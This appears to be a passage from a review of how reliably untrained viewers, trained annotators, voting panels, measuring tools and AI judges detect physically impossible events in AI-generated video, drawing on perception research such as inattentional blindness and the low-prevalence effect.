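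Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inattentional blindness in medicine* that the study can't show whether expertise helps a little. All 25 people without medical training missed the gorilla too, and so few people saw it that the two groups are hard to compare. Other evidence is mixed. In a survey of 699 anaesthesiologists and trainees, only 4.9% reported a gorilla's head in a chest X-ray, with little difference between experienced and inexperienced doctors. But in a simulated traffic stop, about a third of experienced police officers failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with 58% of trainees.

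Some of the difference may be because a gun matters to a police officer, while a gorilla doesn't matter to a radiologist. But radiologists searching for one thing can also miss others that do matter. In another study that Hults and colleagues review, 33 of 50 radiologists looking for lung nodules failed to report a large breast mass in the same scan. A physicist rating videos may therefore know more than an ordinary rater about how wheels roll and still miss a cup floating in the background.

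### Why a confident rater may be wrong

Levin and colleagues (2000) found that people greatly overestimate how many changes they would notice. Simons and Chabris, citing that work, suggest that people see so much detail at any moment that they believe they retain it all.

Missed violations are a reason to be wary of a rater who is certain that a clip is fine. A viewer who doesn't notice a lamppost disappear has no reason to hesitate, because the clip looks to them just like one in which nothing disappeared. Confidence is more useful when a rater has flagged something and can say what happened and where.

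A claim to have noticed something needs checking. At first, three of the 12 students who met the construction workers said they had seen nothing unusual. When the experimenter told them about the swap, they claimed to have noticed it but could not accurately describe any difference between the two people.

Levin and colleagues' finding concerns people's general predictions about themselves, so it doesn't prove that confidence in a particular verdict is worthless. A rater may rightly feel less sure about a crowded street than about a single ball on a table. But a team that relied on its raters' own predictions of whether they would notice a vanishing object would probably overestimate the quality of its data.

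### When violations are rare

People searching for a target miss it more often when it seldom appears. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. The best-known demonstration, by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), used simulated airport baggage screening. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Real targets can be even rarer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* estimates that screening in North America finds three or four breast cancers for every 1,000 women.

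Rarity might make people less sensitive to targets, or it might shift their criterion so that they are more reluctant to report one. The hit and false-alarm rates in the table are averages from *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, in which the same people searched for targets at two levels of prevalence. The other columns are calculated from those averages, so they are approximate.

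| Share of displays with a target | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Youden's J | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58% | 2% | 0.56 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 40% | 0.4% | 0.40 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

Sensitivity (d′) hardly changed. The criterion (c) rose, and that alone was enough to lower J.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, found the same pattern when they pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The criterion shifted by an average of about 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity did not reliably change. Radiologists and airport screeners did not differ reliably from novices. The average shift may be somewhat exaggerated, since smaller studies tended to report more extreme results.

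If 100 of 1,000 clips contain a violation, raters with the hit and false-alarm rates in the first row of the table would catch 58 violations and raise 18 false alarms. Raters with the rates in the second row would catch only 40 but raise about four false alarms. The stricter criterion that raters adopt when violations are rare therefore makes their flags more reliable, but it also means that a larger share of the clips they don't flag contain violations. If video generators improve until violations are rare, raters will probably miss a larger share of those that remain.

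Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in people's criterion when they learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was no target, which may teach people not to expect one. People who rate generated clips can seldom get such feedback, because often nobody has established the right answer, so the laboratory figures may overstate how much their criterion would shift.

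The shift can even reverse when people classify items one at a time without feedback. As clear cases become rare, people start to count milder ones. Raters who see few real violations might similarly begin to flag clips that are merely odd. In most search tasks without feedback, though, researchers have found only that the usual shift shrinks or disappears.

Since the problem is mainly people's criterion for reporting a target, most of the successful remedies make them readier to report one, which usually also increases false alarms. Wolfe and colleagues interrupted long stretches in which targets were rare with short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback. This made people readier to report targets, even after the burst ended. Other researchers gave false feedback that exaggerated how many targets people had missed. This improved detection in one experiment, but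 in a simulated mammography task it made people too ready to report cancer.

Making people wait before they answer can also reduce the shift, and *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards reduced the effect. However, inserting extra test cases with known targets gave no better sensitivity than double screening in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

### Raters who know they are looking for errors

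Inattentional blindness, by definition, applies only to things people do not expect. The gorilla experiments tested people who were counting passes, so they do not show that half of all raters would miss a gorilla when their job is to find errors. A warning can make a great difference. When researchers warned viewers to look for a change of actor, the viewers had little trouble identifying which films contained one. This suggests that a similar warning contributed a good deal to the high scores in IntPhys 2.

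But the warning in the film experiment was specific, and viewers knew to compare the actor before and after the cut. Rensink and colleagues' viewers knew what types of change to expect but not which object would change, and they still took many seconds to find it. Hermens and Zdravković's students had a similar warning and missed at least half of the changes. The low-prevalence effect also occurs in people whose only task is to search.

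A medical example shows how much a specific instruction can add to a general one. Hults and colleagues describe a study of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists doing routine readings, who were already looking for abnormalities, missed the lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients. Every patient had lesions, so the study can't show how many false alarms the narrower search would have raised.

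A rater told to look for "anything physically wrong" is closer to the routine reader. Naming the objects to watch would probably help, as it did with the flickering photographs, but whoever writes the instructions may not know which object a generator will get wrong. Many raters don't get even the general instruction. In preference training, they may only have to choose the clip that looks or moves better, which doesn't require them to check details such as the number of lampposts.

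## What ordinary viewers catch in AI-generated video

Psychologists who test people with staged films choose each violation and where it appears, but a video generator's mistakes are unplanned. One generated clip may contain several mistakes of different kinds and sizes, some lasting only a few frames. To measure how many of these ordinary people catch, researchers need generated clips with a known error, mixed with correct clips. Zhang and colleagues published a test of this kind in March 2026.

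### Sixteen viewers and five generators

The researchers started with 2,486 real videos that each showed one clear physical process. Most were third-person clips of 17 phenomena, such as collisions, melting and reflection. The other 752 were first-person clips of kitchen work. They gave the first frame of each video, with a caption, to five generators released in 2025: Hailuo 2.3, Kling 2.5, Sora 2, Veo 3.1 Fast and Wan 2.2. Each generator produced a continuation.

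For the viewer test, the researchers randomly selected 1,500 of the real videos and kept the 1,121 whose generated versions contained clear physical glitches. They trimmed the generated clips to between four and eight seconds. They also cut the first 20 frames from every clip, real or generated, because the start of a generated clip can reveal that it is generated.

Sixteen people with no training and no connection to the researchers watched the clips in random order. Half the clips were real and half were generated, and nobody saw both versions of the same scene. The viewers were told to judge whether each clip looked physically realistic, using only what they could see, and to answer "realistic" if they saw no clear glitch. They made over 12,000 judgements, about 750 each.

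Youden's J, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, was between 0.249 and 0.371 for third-person clips, depending on the generator, and between 0.484 and 0.618 for first-person clips.

### How many faulty clips they passed

Zhang and colleagues conclude that untrained people "reliably" detect physical inconsistencies. The raters did consistently better than chance, with J well above zero for every generator and both viewpoints, but a group can do this and still miss a large share of the errors.

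J alone doesn't determine how large that share is. A J of 0.31 could mean that viewers accepted every real clip and 69% of the faulty ones, or 80% of the real clips and 49% of the faulty ones. *VeriPhy* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes the hit rate in a table comparing the study's results with those of its own video-checking system. Viewers flagged 52.7% of the faulty clips, so they passed 47.3%. J averaged about 0.43 over the two viewpoints, which means they must have accepted about 91% of the real clips.

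Viewers did worse than this on third-person clips, where they missed at least half of the faulty ones. A hit rate can't be lower than J, and J averaged 0.56 for first-person clips, so viewers caught at least 56% of the faulty first-person clips. Since the hit rate averaged 52.7% across the two viewpoints, they caught at most about 49% of the faulty third-person clips. The table gives a more exact estimate, which assumes that viewers raised false alarms equally often for both viewpoints.

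| | Third-person clips | First-person clips | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youden's J | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Faulty clips caught | about 40% | about 65% | 52.7% |
| Faulty clips passed | about 60% | about 35% | 47.3% |
| Real clips wrongly flagged | about 9% | about 9% | about 9% |

"Reliably" is too strong a word for that, especially since the researchers included only faulty clips with clear glitches. They left out clips with subtle errors, which viewers would presumably have missed more often.

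The instruction to call a clip realistic unless it had a clear glitch probably lowered the hit rate. Zhang and colleagues chose it so that viewers would not penalise ambiguous but plausible motion, and they describe the resulting realism scores as upper bounds. The pooled rates give a signal-detection sensitivity (d′) of about 1.4 and a criterion of about 0.6, which means viewers were fairly reluctant to flag clips. With the same d′ and a neutral criterion, they would pass about 24% of the faulty clips instead of 47%, but they would also flag about 24% of the real ones. If viewers would otherwise have had a neutral criterion, the instruction could account for up to half of the misses.

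Sixteen viewers is also a small sample. The large number of judgements makes the result precise for these 16 people but doesn't show how typical they are. If J varied between individuals with a standard deviation of 0.15, for example, the average of 16 people could be 0.07 too high or too low. An error that size would not change the general picture, but it would make small differences between generators hard to interpret. The viewers were also unusual because they had judged hundreds of clips, half of them faulty. People who seldom see a glitch tend to become more reluctant to report one.

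A more serious problem is that every clip with a glitch was generated and every clip without one was real. A viewer who flagged a clip because its textures looked waxy would have scored a hit without noticing the glitch. Zhang and colleagues told viewers to judge physical realism, but testing how well they did so would require a third set of clips, generated but free of glitches. If viewers sometimes reacted to the artificial look instead, they noticed even fewer of the glitches than the hit rate suggests.

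### Which errors stood out

In third-person clips, viewers did best with rigid objects moving and solid objects changing shape, and worse with optics and heat. In the kitchen clips, they did best with cutting, breaking, folding and mixing, and worse with heating, friction, liquids and grains. Zhang and colleagues suggest that errors in optics and heat are less visible or take more specialised knowledge to recognise. The first explanation fits the experiments on shadows and reflections, in which people missed many errors even when they knew which object to examine.

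J was also higher for scenes in which things changed quickly. The strength of the forces involved had a less consistent effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an AI model, rated each scene on both factors. Three researchers with doctoral-level knowledge of physics independently rated 335 of the videos, and their ratings correlated with the model's at just over 0.7.

Generators may make worse mistakes with fast or rigid motion, so these differences don't necessarily mean that people are better at judging it. When a plate falls and breaks, a generator has to determine where many pieces go, and Zhang and colleagues show one clip in which the plate hits the floor and ends up intact. A slight error in how a candle flame flickers is much less noticeable.

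The same applies to the advantage of first-person clips, which exists even though a moving camera can hide a change. Zhang and colleagues think that generators make more obvious errors in these clips because they have had less first-person video to train on and handle the camera's movement poorly. Trained annotators found an average of 1.56 glitches per first-person clip, compared with 1.28 per third-person clip. Objects that appeared, vanished or changed identity were also among the most common faults, and people are good at catching those when they are looking in the right place.

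### What trained annotators found

Zhang and colleagues also recruited 90 annotators with degrees in science or engineering and some undergraduate physics. They completed six training sessions, and the best 38 became senior annotators. Two people separately examined each generated video with slow-motion playback, then a senior annotator reviewed their work and settled any disagreements. For every glitch, the annotators recorded the time to a tenth of a second, the type of failure, a severity from 1 (barely noticeable) to 5, and an explanation of what was physically wrong.

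Viewers found at least one glitch in 83.3% of third-person clips and 93.5% of first-person clips. Across generators, the rate ranged from 73.8% for Kling 2.5's third-person clips to 97.5% for Veo 3.1 Fast's first-person clips.

These percentages are much higher than the share of clips that untrained viewers flagged, but the two are not directly comparable. The annotators' figure is the share of all generated clips in which they reported a glitch, while the viewers' figure is the share they caught of clips already known to have a clear one. People trained to look for faults frame by frame may also report some that aren't there. The annotators examined only generated clips, so nobody knows how often they would have reported glitches in real footage.

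The annotators also defined failure broadly. The most common type was a "temporal coherence breakdown", in which an object's texture or fine detail changes abruptly for no physical reason. A carpet whose pattern shimmers breaks the rule that objects keep their properties, but many viewers would call it poor picture quality, and for most purposes it matters less than a cup that falls upwards.

If the annotators were right, though, an untrained viewer's approval was weak evidence that a clip from these generators had no glitch. Out of 1,000 third-person clips, about 833 would contain a glitch. Viewers who caught 40% of those and wrongly flagged 9% of the other 167 would approve about 500 faulty clips and 150 correct ones. About 77% of the clips they approved would therefore contain a glitch, and the figure would probably be higher because the 40% comes from clear glitches only.

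### AI judges on the same clips

Zhang and colleagues gave the same task, labeling each video realistic or unrealistic, to ten AI models that accept both pictures and text. The table shows five of the ten, using averages that Xu and colleagues compiled.

| Judge | J, third-person | J, first-person | Faulty clips flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained viewers | 0.31 | 0.56 | 52.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.11 | 0.06 | 16.9% |
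| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.03 | 0.01 | 14.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.06 | 0.02 | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 10.5% |
| Cosmos Reason 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.2% |

Gemini 3.0 Pro had the highest J of the ten for both viewpoints, but it caught less than a third as many faulty clips as the untrained viewers did. Its rates imply that it flagged 8% or 9% of the real clips, about the same as the viewers, so a stricter threshold for flagging clips doesn't fully explain why it missed more faulty ones. Qwen3-VL-32B flagged more faulty clips than Claude or GPT-5.2, but it also flagged about 12% of the real ones, so it was hardly any better at telling the two apart.

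Giving some of the models more frames from each video didn't consistently help. On clips from Kling 2.5, Gemini's J fell from 0.137 to 0.081 when it received ten frames a second instead of one. Letting the models reason for longer made a difference of at most about 0.02. Zhang and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning makes so little difference because the models never pick up the brief visual details that reveal a glitch.

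The models' explanations were also often wrong. In one clip, a piece of ice sprays water for no reason and then grows as it melts. The trained annotators reported both errors, while Gemini 3.1 Pro cited a shadow that wasn't there. Such a model may label a clip correctly by accident, so a correct label is weak evidence that it detected the violation.

All these models are now several generations old, so the table doesn't show how well a current AI judge would do. Independent researchers also can't fully repeat the comparison. Xu and colleagues point out that the public release omits the real clips for copyright reasons, and that nobody has verified that the clips without a reported glitch are free of glitches, so J can't be calculated for a new judge.

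### Real or generated?

Far more studies have people judge whether a clip is real or generated. The one closest to physics is *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which used 40 real videos and 40 matching ones from Veo 3.1. Half of the real videos showed physics demonstrations, and the rest were professional footage of nature, wildlife, food and sport. Forty people first watched 20 five-second clips and described what happened in each. They then watched 20 others and said whether each was AI-generated. A camera tracked their eyes during both tasks.

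Viewers were right 66.4% of the time. Missed generated clips made up 18.1% of all judgements and false alarms 15.5%. Half of the clips were generated, so viewers missed about 36% of the generated clips and wrongly flagged about 31% of the real ones, which gives a J of 0.33. (A caption in the paper swaps the two kinds of error, but J would be the same.) Accuracy was higher on the physics demonstrations (70.8%) than on the professional footage (62.0%).

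Eye tracking suggests that people missed some errors because they were looking elsewhere. In one generated clip, an orange ball rolls quickly across the scene while a tennis ball slowly turns from green to brown. People who thought the clip was real had looked less at the tennis ball. In another, a burning stick bursts a balloon while one stick on the apparatus becomes two. People who only had to describe the clip watched the balloon, while those looking for signs of AI spread their attention more widely and looked more at the sticks. The researchers picked out these two examples, so they illustrate the effect of attention but can't show how many misses it explains.

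People did worse in *The Turing Reel*, a test published in January 2026 by Runway, which sells a video generator. In it, 1,043 people each judged ten real clips and ten that Runway's Gen-4.5 model generated from the first frame of a real video. They were right 57.1% of the time, with a J of 0.14. They got 58% to 65% right on clips of people, but 45% to 47% on animals and architecture, which is worse than guessing.

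Runway has an interest in showing that its videos look real, and it chose the scenes, though it took some precautions, such as generating each clip only once and not replacing the bad ones. Its headline claim that fewer than 10% of people could tell the difference also depends on a strict pass mark, which only 99 people met by getting at least 15 of the 20 clips right. Someone who is right 65% of the time in the long run would reach that mark in only about a quarter of such tests. However, if all 1,043 people had guessed, about 22 would still have reached it.

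The largest study of this kind, *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025), used still images. It collected 749,828 judgements from 50,444 people on 149 photographs and 450 images from three generators. The researchers made more than 3,000 images and kept those that didn't look artificial at first glance. They sorted the flaws into five types: distorted anatomy, a glossy or plastic style, objects that could not work, violations of physics and breaches of social custom. How often people recognised an image as generated depended on the type of flaw, the complexity of the scene and how long they could look at the image.

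A still image can't show a ball that falls too slowly, so Kamali and colleagues' results bear more on lighting than on motion.

### Why the two questions give different answers

A viewer can correctly judge whether a clip is AI-generated and still misjudge whether its events are physically possible, or vice versa. A generated clip can show possible events, and real footage played backward can show impossible ones.

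Suppose that 20 out of 100 generated clips show an impossible event. A viewer who catches all 20 and can only guess about the other 80 will label about 60 of the 100 clips as generated. The viewer seems hardly better than chance at recognising generated video, despite spotting every violation. Many of Runway's clips may have contained no visible error, so its result doesn't mean that people overlook nearly half of all physical errors.

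A viewer who correctly answers "generated" has not necessarily noticed a physical violation. When Shi and colleagues asked people how they had decided, 25 of the 40 described looking for things that didn't make sense, such as objects that defied the laws of nature. The other 15 relied on a general impression, such as artificial-looking textures or a scene that looked too perfect. Raters who rely on such impressions will keep recognising generated clips as long as the clips look too perfect, regardless of how the objects in them behave.

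People can also notice a violation and still call a clip real. In a study of deepfakes that Kamali and colleagues describe, people noticed visual flaws but rarely attributed them to manipulation. Someone who sees a ball jump may blame a dropped frame or a bad edit, but would probably flag the clip if asked about its physics.

The two questions also lead to different false alarms. People may think unusual real footage, such as a rare cloud formation, is AI-generated even if its physics looks right to them. Shi and colleagues' viewers wrongly flagged about 31% of real clips when asked about AI, while Zhang and colleagues' viewers wrongly flagged about 9% when asked about physical realism. The wording of the question can't explain the whole gap, because the studies used different clips and Zhang and colleagues discouraged viewers from flagging clips they were unsure about.

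Tests of whether people can tell real video from generated video are therefore only indirect evidence of how well they judge physics. The physics demonstrations in Shi and colleagues' study come closest to direct evidence. An accuracy of 70.8% on those clips corresponds to a J of 0.42, about the same as the 0.43 in Zhang and colleagues' study. The similarity may be a coincidence, but it would make sense if people recognised both sets of generated clips mainly by the same visible mistakes.

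### Whether newer generators are harder to catch

Video generators have improved quickly, so viewers may have become worse at detecting generated video during 2026. Three studies from the second half of the year measured how well people distinguish real from generated video, but none tested their judgments about physics.

In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), 20 reviewers labelled real and generated videos of crisis events as "real", "generated" or "uncertain". Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, tested people on videos from seven recent models, each showing a single person speaking in public. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people clips of history, film and nature. That study appeared in November 2026 but used generators from 2025.

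| Study | Generated clips called generated | Real clips called generated | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway, January 2026 | 56% | 42% | 0.14 |
| Shi and colleagues, 2026 | 64% | 31% | 0.33 |
| *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, August 2026 | 60% | 23% | 0.38 |
| Shykula and colleagues, September 2026 | 53% | 24% | 0.29 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, November 2026 | 57% | 36% | 0.21 |

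These figures show no downward trend. Shykula and colleagues subtitled their paper "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", but their participants did better than those in Runway's test eight months earlier. Viewers' ability could still be declining, because the studies differ in almost every other way. For example, Shykula and colleagues used only clips of people, which were the easiest kind in Runway's test.

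The choice of generator and method matters at least as much as the date. Recognition of the crisis videos varied sharply by source. In Sarfraz and colleagues' study, people recognised 79% of the clips that a generator made from a starting image but only 43% of those made from text alone. Gen-4.5 also worked from starting images, and people recognised only 56% of its clips. To find out whether detection is falling, researchers would have to show similar people the same scenes from older and newer generators.

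Zhang and colleagues' comparison of five generators gives a better hint about physics, because it used the same viewers, types of scene and question for each one. Trained annotators judged that Kling 2.5 made the fewest and mildest errors in third-person clips. Viewers were also worst at catching its errors in these clips, with a J of 0.249, even though the researchers had chosen all of the faulty clips for their clear glitches. This suggests that as generators improve, their remaining errors will be harder to see as well as rarer. The pattern was less clear for first-person clips, where viewers again did worst with Kling 2.5 but Sora 2 made the fewest and mildest errors.

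## Ways to make raters more reliable

A rater who approves a faulty clip may have missed the error, may not have known it was an error, or may have noticed something odd and decided not to report it. Most fixes address only one of these failures, and some make another one worse.

### Examples and practice

Examples help raters who are unsure what counts as an error. Correct clips show them how things normally move in that kind of footage, as the ten practice clips in IntPhys 2 did. Faulty clips mainly change raters' threshold for flagging, by showing them how serious an error has to be before they should report it.

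Practice may also improve accuracy. Some of the best evidence comes from fact-checking, where raters also have to find errors in an AI system's output. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues asked people recruited online whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time at first and 82.7% in a later round, after the same pool had gained experience. People who were good at the task may have been more likely to come back, so practice may not explain the whole gain. Fact-checkers can also get better at searching the web, which doesn't help anyone judge a clip.

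Practice is unlikely to correct a false belief if the rater never learns the right answer. Bicycle racers, for example, misjudge how wheels move despite years of experience with them. Training might work better if it showed raters a hoop and a disc rolling down the same ramp and pointed out that the disc reaches the bottom first, though they might not apply this to other rolling objects.

### Slow motion and replays

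Slow playback makes brief errors easier to see. A 60-millisecond delay between two colliding balls fills about two frames of ordinary video, but at quarter speed it lasts about a quarter of a second.

Slow playback also makes speed errors harder to spot. At quarter speed, a ball dropped from two metres takes 2.6 seconds to land under real gravity and 3.6 seconds under half gravity, and few people would know which is right. Raters should therefore watch at normal speed first, then slow the clip down to check contacts and sudden changes.

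Replays give a rater more chances to notice a violation. If a rater had a 40% chance of noticing it on each viewing, and the viewings were independent, the chance of noticing it at least once in three viewings would be 78%. But a rater who watches the main character every time gains much less. Telling raters to watch the background on the second viewing would probably help more than a replay button alone.

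The annotators in Zhang and colleagues' study used slow motion, but they also had training and a senior reviewer, so we can't tell from the study how much the slow motion helped.

Replays take time, so raters produce less training data, and AISI asks whether the extra time for reflection is worth that loss. It notes that the best policy is to decide quickly on both very easy and very hard cases. Raters need only one viewing to see that a cup is floating upwards, and more viewings won't tell them that the liquid in a teapot is supposed to be molasses.

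### Questions about one object or one law

Raters know where to look if they are asked "How many lampposts were there before the bus passed, and how many afterwards?" instead of "Is anything physically wrong with this clip?" They can also answer the specific question without knowing any physics, and someone else can then decide whether the answer describes an impossible event. This also helps with false beliefs, because a rater who thinks it is normal for the hoop and the disc to finish together can still correctly report that they did.

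Knowing what to ask is difficult. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had an AI model split questions into smaller ones, about nine each on average, and pass the ones it was least sure of to people. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 on factual questions that needed a web search, but it fell by 42 on difficult science questions and did not change on detecting deception by an AI system. These figures are rough because the comparison used only 122 questions. The method failed on deception because the model's smaller questions covered the topics of the conversations, such as gardening, and not whether the AI in them was behaving suspiciously.

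A physics questionnaire could fail in the same way. If every question is about a woman feeding pigeons in a video, raters may not report that the bench behind her is sinking into the pavement. They therefore still need a general question, preferably before the specific ones draw their attention away.

### Comparing two clips

Side-by-side comparison removes the effect of a rater's threshold, and it is most useful when one of the clips is known to be correct.

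Physics-IQ, a test of video generators, supplies such clips. For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) filmed 66 physical events, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the way. A generator receives up to three seconds of a video's opening, or only the last frame of that opening, and has to produce the next five seconds.

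The conference version, *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles* (2026), also reports a test of human judgement. The researchers recruited five doctoral students in computer science who were familiar with research on video generation or computer vision. The students saw pairs of clips from 25 of the events and chose the one that looked more physically plausible. Each student judged 40 pairs with one real and one generated clip, and 20 pairs with clips from two different generators. The researchers blurred all the clips equally so that differences in sharpness would not sway the students. They conclude that the students' choices broadly agreed with the benchmark's ranking of the generators, particularly when the generators differed greatly in quality.

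This is weak evidence about ordinary raters. The students compared real and generated clips 200 times, about 25 times for each of the eight models, so chance alone could shift a model's result by 20 percentage points. The blurring was sensible, but it may have hidden small physical errors. Raters can also rank generators correctly while missing many of the violations in each clip.

### How many votes to require

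Several raters can make up for one another's accidental misses, but the result depends heavily on how many objections it takes to flag a clip. If each of five raters independently flags a clip with probability p, the probability that at least k of them flag it is

P(at least k) = Σ C(5, i) pⁱ (1 − p)⁵⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to 5

where C(5, i) is the number of ways to choose i raters out of five. The table applies this to an easy violation, which each rater has a 60% chance of catching, and a hard one, which each has a 30% chance of catching. Each rater also wrongly flags 10% of possible clips.

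| When the panel flags a clip | Easy violations caught | Hard violations caught | Possible clips wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater working alone objects | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| At least one of five objects | 99% | 83% | 41% |
| At least two of five object | 91% | 47% | 8% |
| At least three of five object (a majority) | 68% | 16% | 1% |

Compared with a single rater, a majority vote catches more of the easy violations but only half as many of the hard ones. Flagging a clip whenever any rater objects catches most of the hard violations but also produces many false alarms. Requiring two objections works better than a single rater on every measure.

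In a batch of 1,000 clips with 100 hard violations, a majority vote would catch 16 violations and raise about 8 false alarms. Flagging every clip that any rater objects to would catch 83 and raise about 369. Flagging this way may still be worthwhile if a flag only sends the clip to a second viewer, who would have to check about 450 clips instead of 1,000. It would be more useful if raters who objected noted what happened and when, so the second viewer knew where to look.

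### Shared blind spots

The figures in the table are correct only if raters miss violations independently, which is rarely true. If a bus blocks the view of a change, no rater can see it, and raters who share a false belief about motion will accept the same wrong motion.

Suppose that half of the violations are invisible to every rater, and each rater has a 60% chance of catching any of the others. Each rater still catches 30% overall. But flagging whenever any rater objects now catches only 49% of the violations instead of 83%, and adding more raters could not raise that above 50%. The majority rule catches 34% instead of 16%, because several raters tend to notice the same visible violations, but it still misses two-thirds of all violations.

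Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers gave each sentence between five and six ratings on average. If five raters who are each right 75.1% of the time made independent errors, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. The actual majority was right 80.6% of the time, so voting brought little more than a third of the gain expected from independent errors.

A majority vote can make an error look reliable, because sometimes most raters make the same mistake. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave people questions meant to be easy. When one question asked about an event that had never happened, three out of four people named a real treaty.

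More education doesn't always make raters more reliable. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience rated educational videos, one of which placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division. An AI judge found the error, but all 12 people accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One commented that they didn't know enough about the subject to judge.

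Panels work better if their members are likely to make different mistakes. A team could ask one rater to watch the background, another to count objects and a third to check contact between objects. AISI also proposes to study discussion among raters. One rater could point out a missing lamppost that the others overlooked, but a confident majority could also talk that rater out of a correct objection. Recording everyone's verdict before the discussion would at least preserve the objection.

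### Weighting by confidence

Giving more weight to confident answers helps only if confident raters are more often right, and a rater who misses a violation has no reason to feel unsure. Suppose a lamppost disappears during a clip. Two raters miss it and are 95% sure the clip is fine, while a third is 60% sure the lamppost disappeared. Weighting by confidence increases the wrong answer's lead, even though the third rater's report is the one worth checking.

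A team could instead weight raters by their accuracy on test clips with known answers. For physics, such clips are easy to make with simulated scenes. But a rater who is good at spotting vanished objects may not be good at judging falls, so the test would have to cover both.

### Measuring the clip

Measuring instruments avoid problems of attention and belief by replacing part of the human judgement. Physics-IQ compares the generated clip with the film of what really happened. Software marks the parts of the picture where something moves, then calculates how well the two sets of marks overlap:

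overlap = area marked in both clips / area marked in either clip

For example, if a ball's movement covers 1,000 pixels in each clip and 600 of those pixels are the same in both, the two movements cover 1,400 pixels in total and the overlap is 600/1,400, or 43%. The full score also depends on when the movement happens, how much there is and how closely the pictures match. Real events never repeat exactly, so Motamed and colleagues filmed every event twice and counted the match between the two films as a score of 100%.

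This works only if the film and the instructions to the generator are good. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found flaws in 57.6% of the samples. Some text prompts were vague or wrong, and some films contained movements unrelated to the event being tested. The corrections, together with a new scoring method, reversed the order of about a quarter of all pairs in a ranking of six generators (Kendall's τ between the old and new rankings was 0.46).

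A clip can also differ from the film without violating any law. A domino that falls slightly to the left may be just as possible as one that falls to the right. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, therefore measure whether the events in a clip obey a particular law, without a reference film. They choose relationships in which unknown quantities cancel. A ball launched at 45 degrees, for instance, should rise to a quarter of the horizontal distance it covers before returning to its starting height:

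H / R = 1/4

This relationship holds at any picture scale and any ball speed, so the software can measure both distances in pixels. But it also holds under any strength of gravity, so the test would not catch a throw that looks as if it happened on the Moon.

Gao and colleagues ran the instrument on 480 simple animations, all of which obeyed the relevant laws, and it gave them an average of 97.5 points out of 100. This shows that the instrument seldom penalises correct motion, but the test did not measure how well it detects faulty motion.

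They also compared its scores with human ratings of 320 generated clips. For each pair of clips showing the same task, they checked whether the instrument and a human rater ranked the two in the same order, with ties as a third possibility. As a further comparison, they used an AI model that scored the clips directly.

| Comparison | Same order, from separate ratings | Same choice, when people compared two clips directly |
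|---|---|---|
| Measuring instrument and people | 51.6% | 53.1% |
| AI model and people | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| People with each other | 56.6% | 58.5% |

People agreed with each other only slightly more than half the time, and the instrument agreed with them almost as often. Showing people two clips together made little difference, although the two columns use different pairs and treat unclear cases differently. Agreement with people is also a questionable goal here, because if people accept balls that fall too slowly, an instrument that correctly marks down those clips will agree with them less often.

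### AI judges

An AI judge can check every clip without getting tired, and developers can train it to look for physical errors. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *PhyDetEx*, trained one on 2,588 pairs of videos. One video in each pair was real. To make the other, they rewrote the real video's caption to describe something impossible and gave the new caption to a video generator. The model learned to classify videos as plausible or implausible and to explain why.

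They tested it on 250 plausible and 250 implausible clips. The plausible clips included both real and generated video, so the model could not succeed just by recognising generated video, as viewers could in Zhang and colleagues' test.

| Model | Implausible clips caught | Plausible clips wrongly flagged | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.2% | 13.6% | 0.44 |
| After training (PhyDetEx) | 75.6% | 10.8% | 0.65 |

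Training raised the hit rate and lowered the false-alarm rate, so the model did more than lower its threshold for flagging. However, people decided which test clips were implausible, so a model that caught a subtle violation they had missed would be penalised.

Changing the instructions had a different effect. When Wang and colleagues told another model that the clips were generated, it caught more of the implausible ones but also flagged more of the plausible ones. The model's threshold for flagging a clip seems to have shifted, as people's can when their instructions change.

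Newer models are much better overall but still have weaknesses in visual perception. Gao and colleagues cite a result from *Physics Question Scene Graph* in which GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from 2026, got 88.4% of questions about the objects in generated videos right but only 64.6% of questions about the physics. The November 2026 test by Kelly and colleagues contains 544 text and picture questions that most people find easy. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging directions. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 questions about things people see easily, also found consistent weaknesses.

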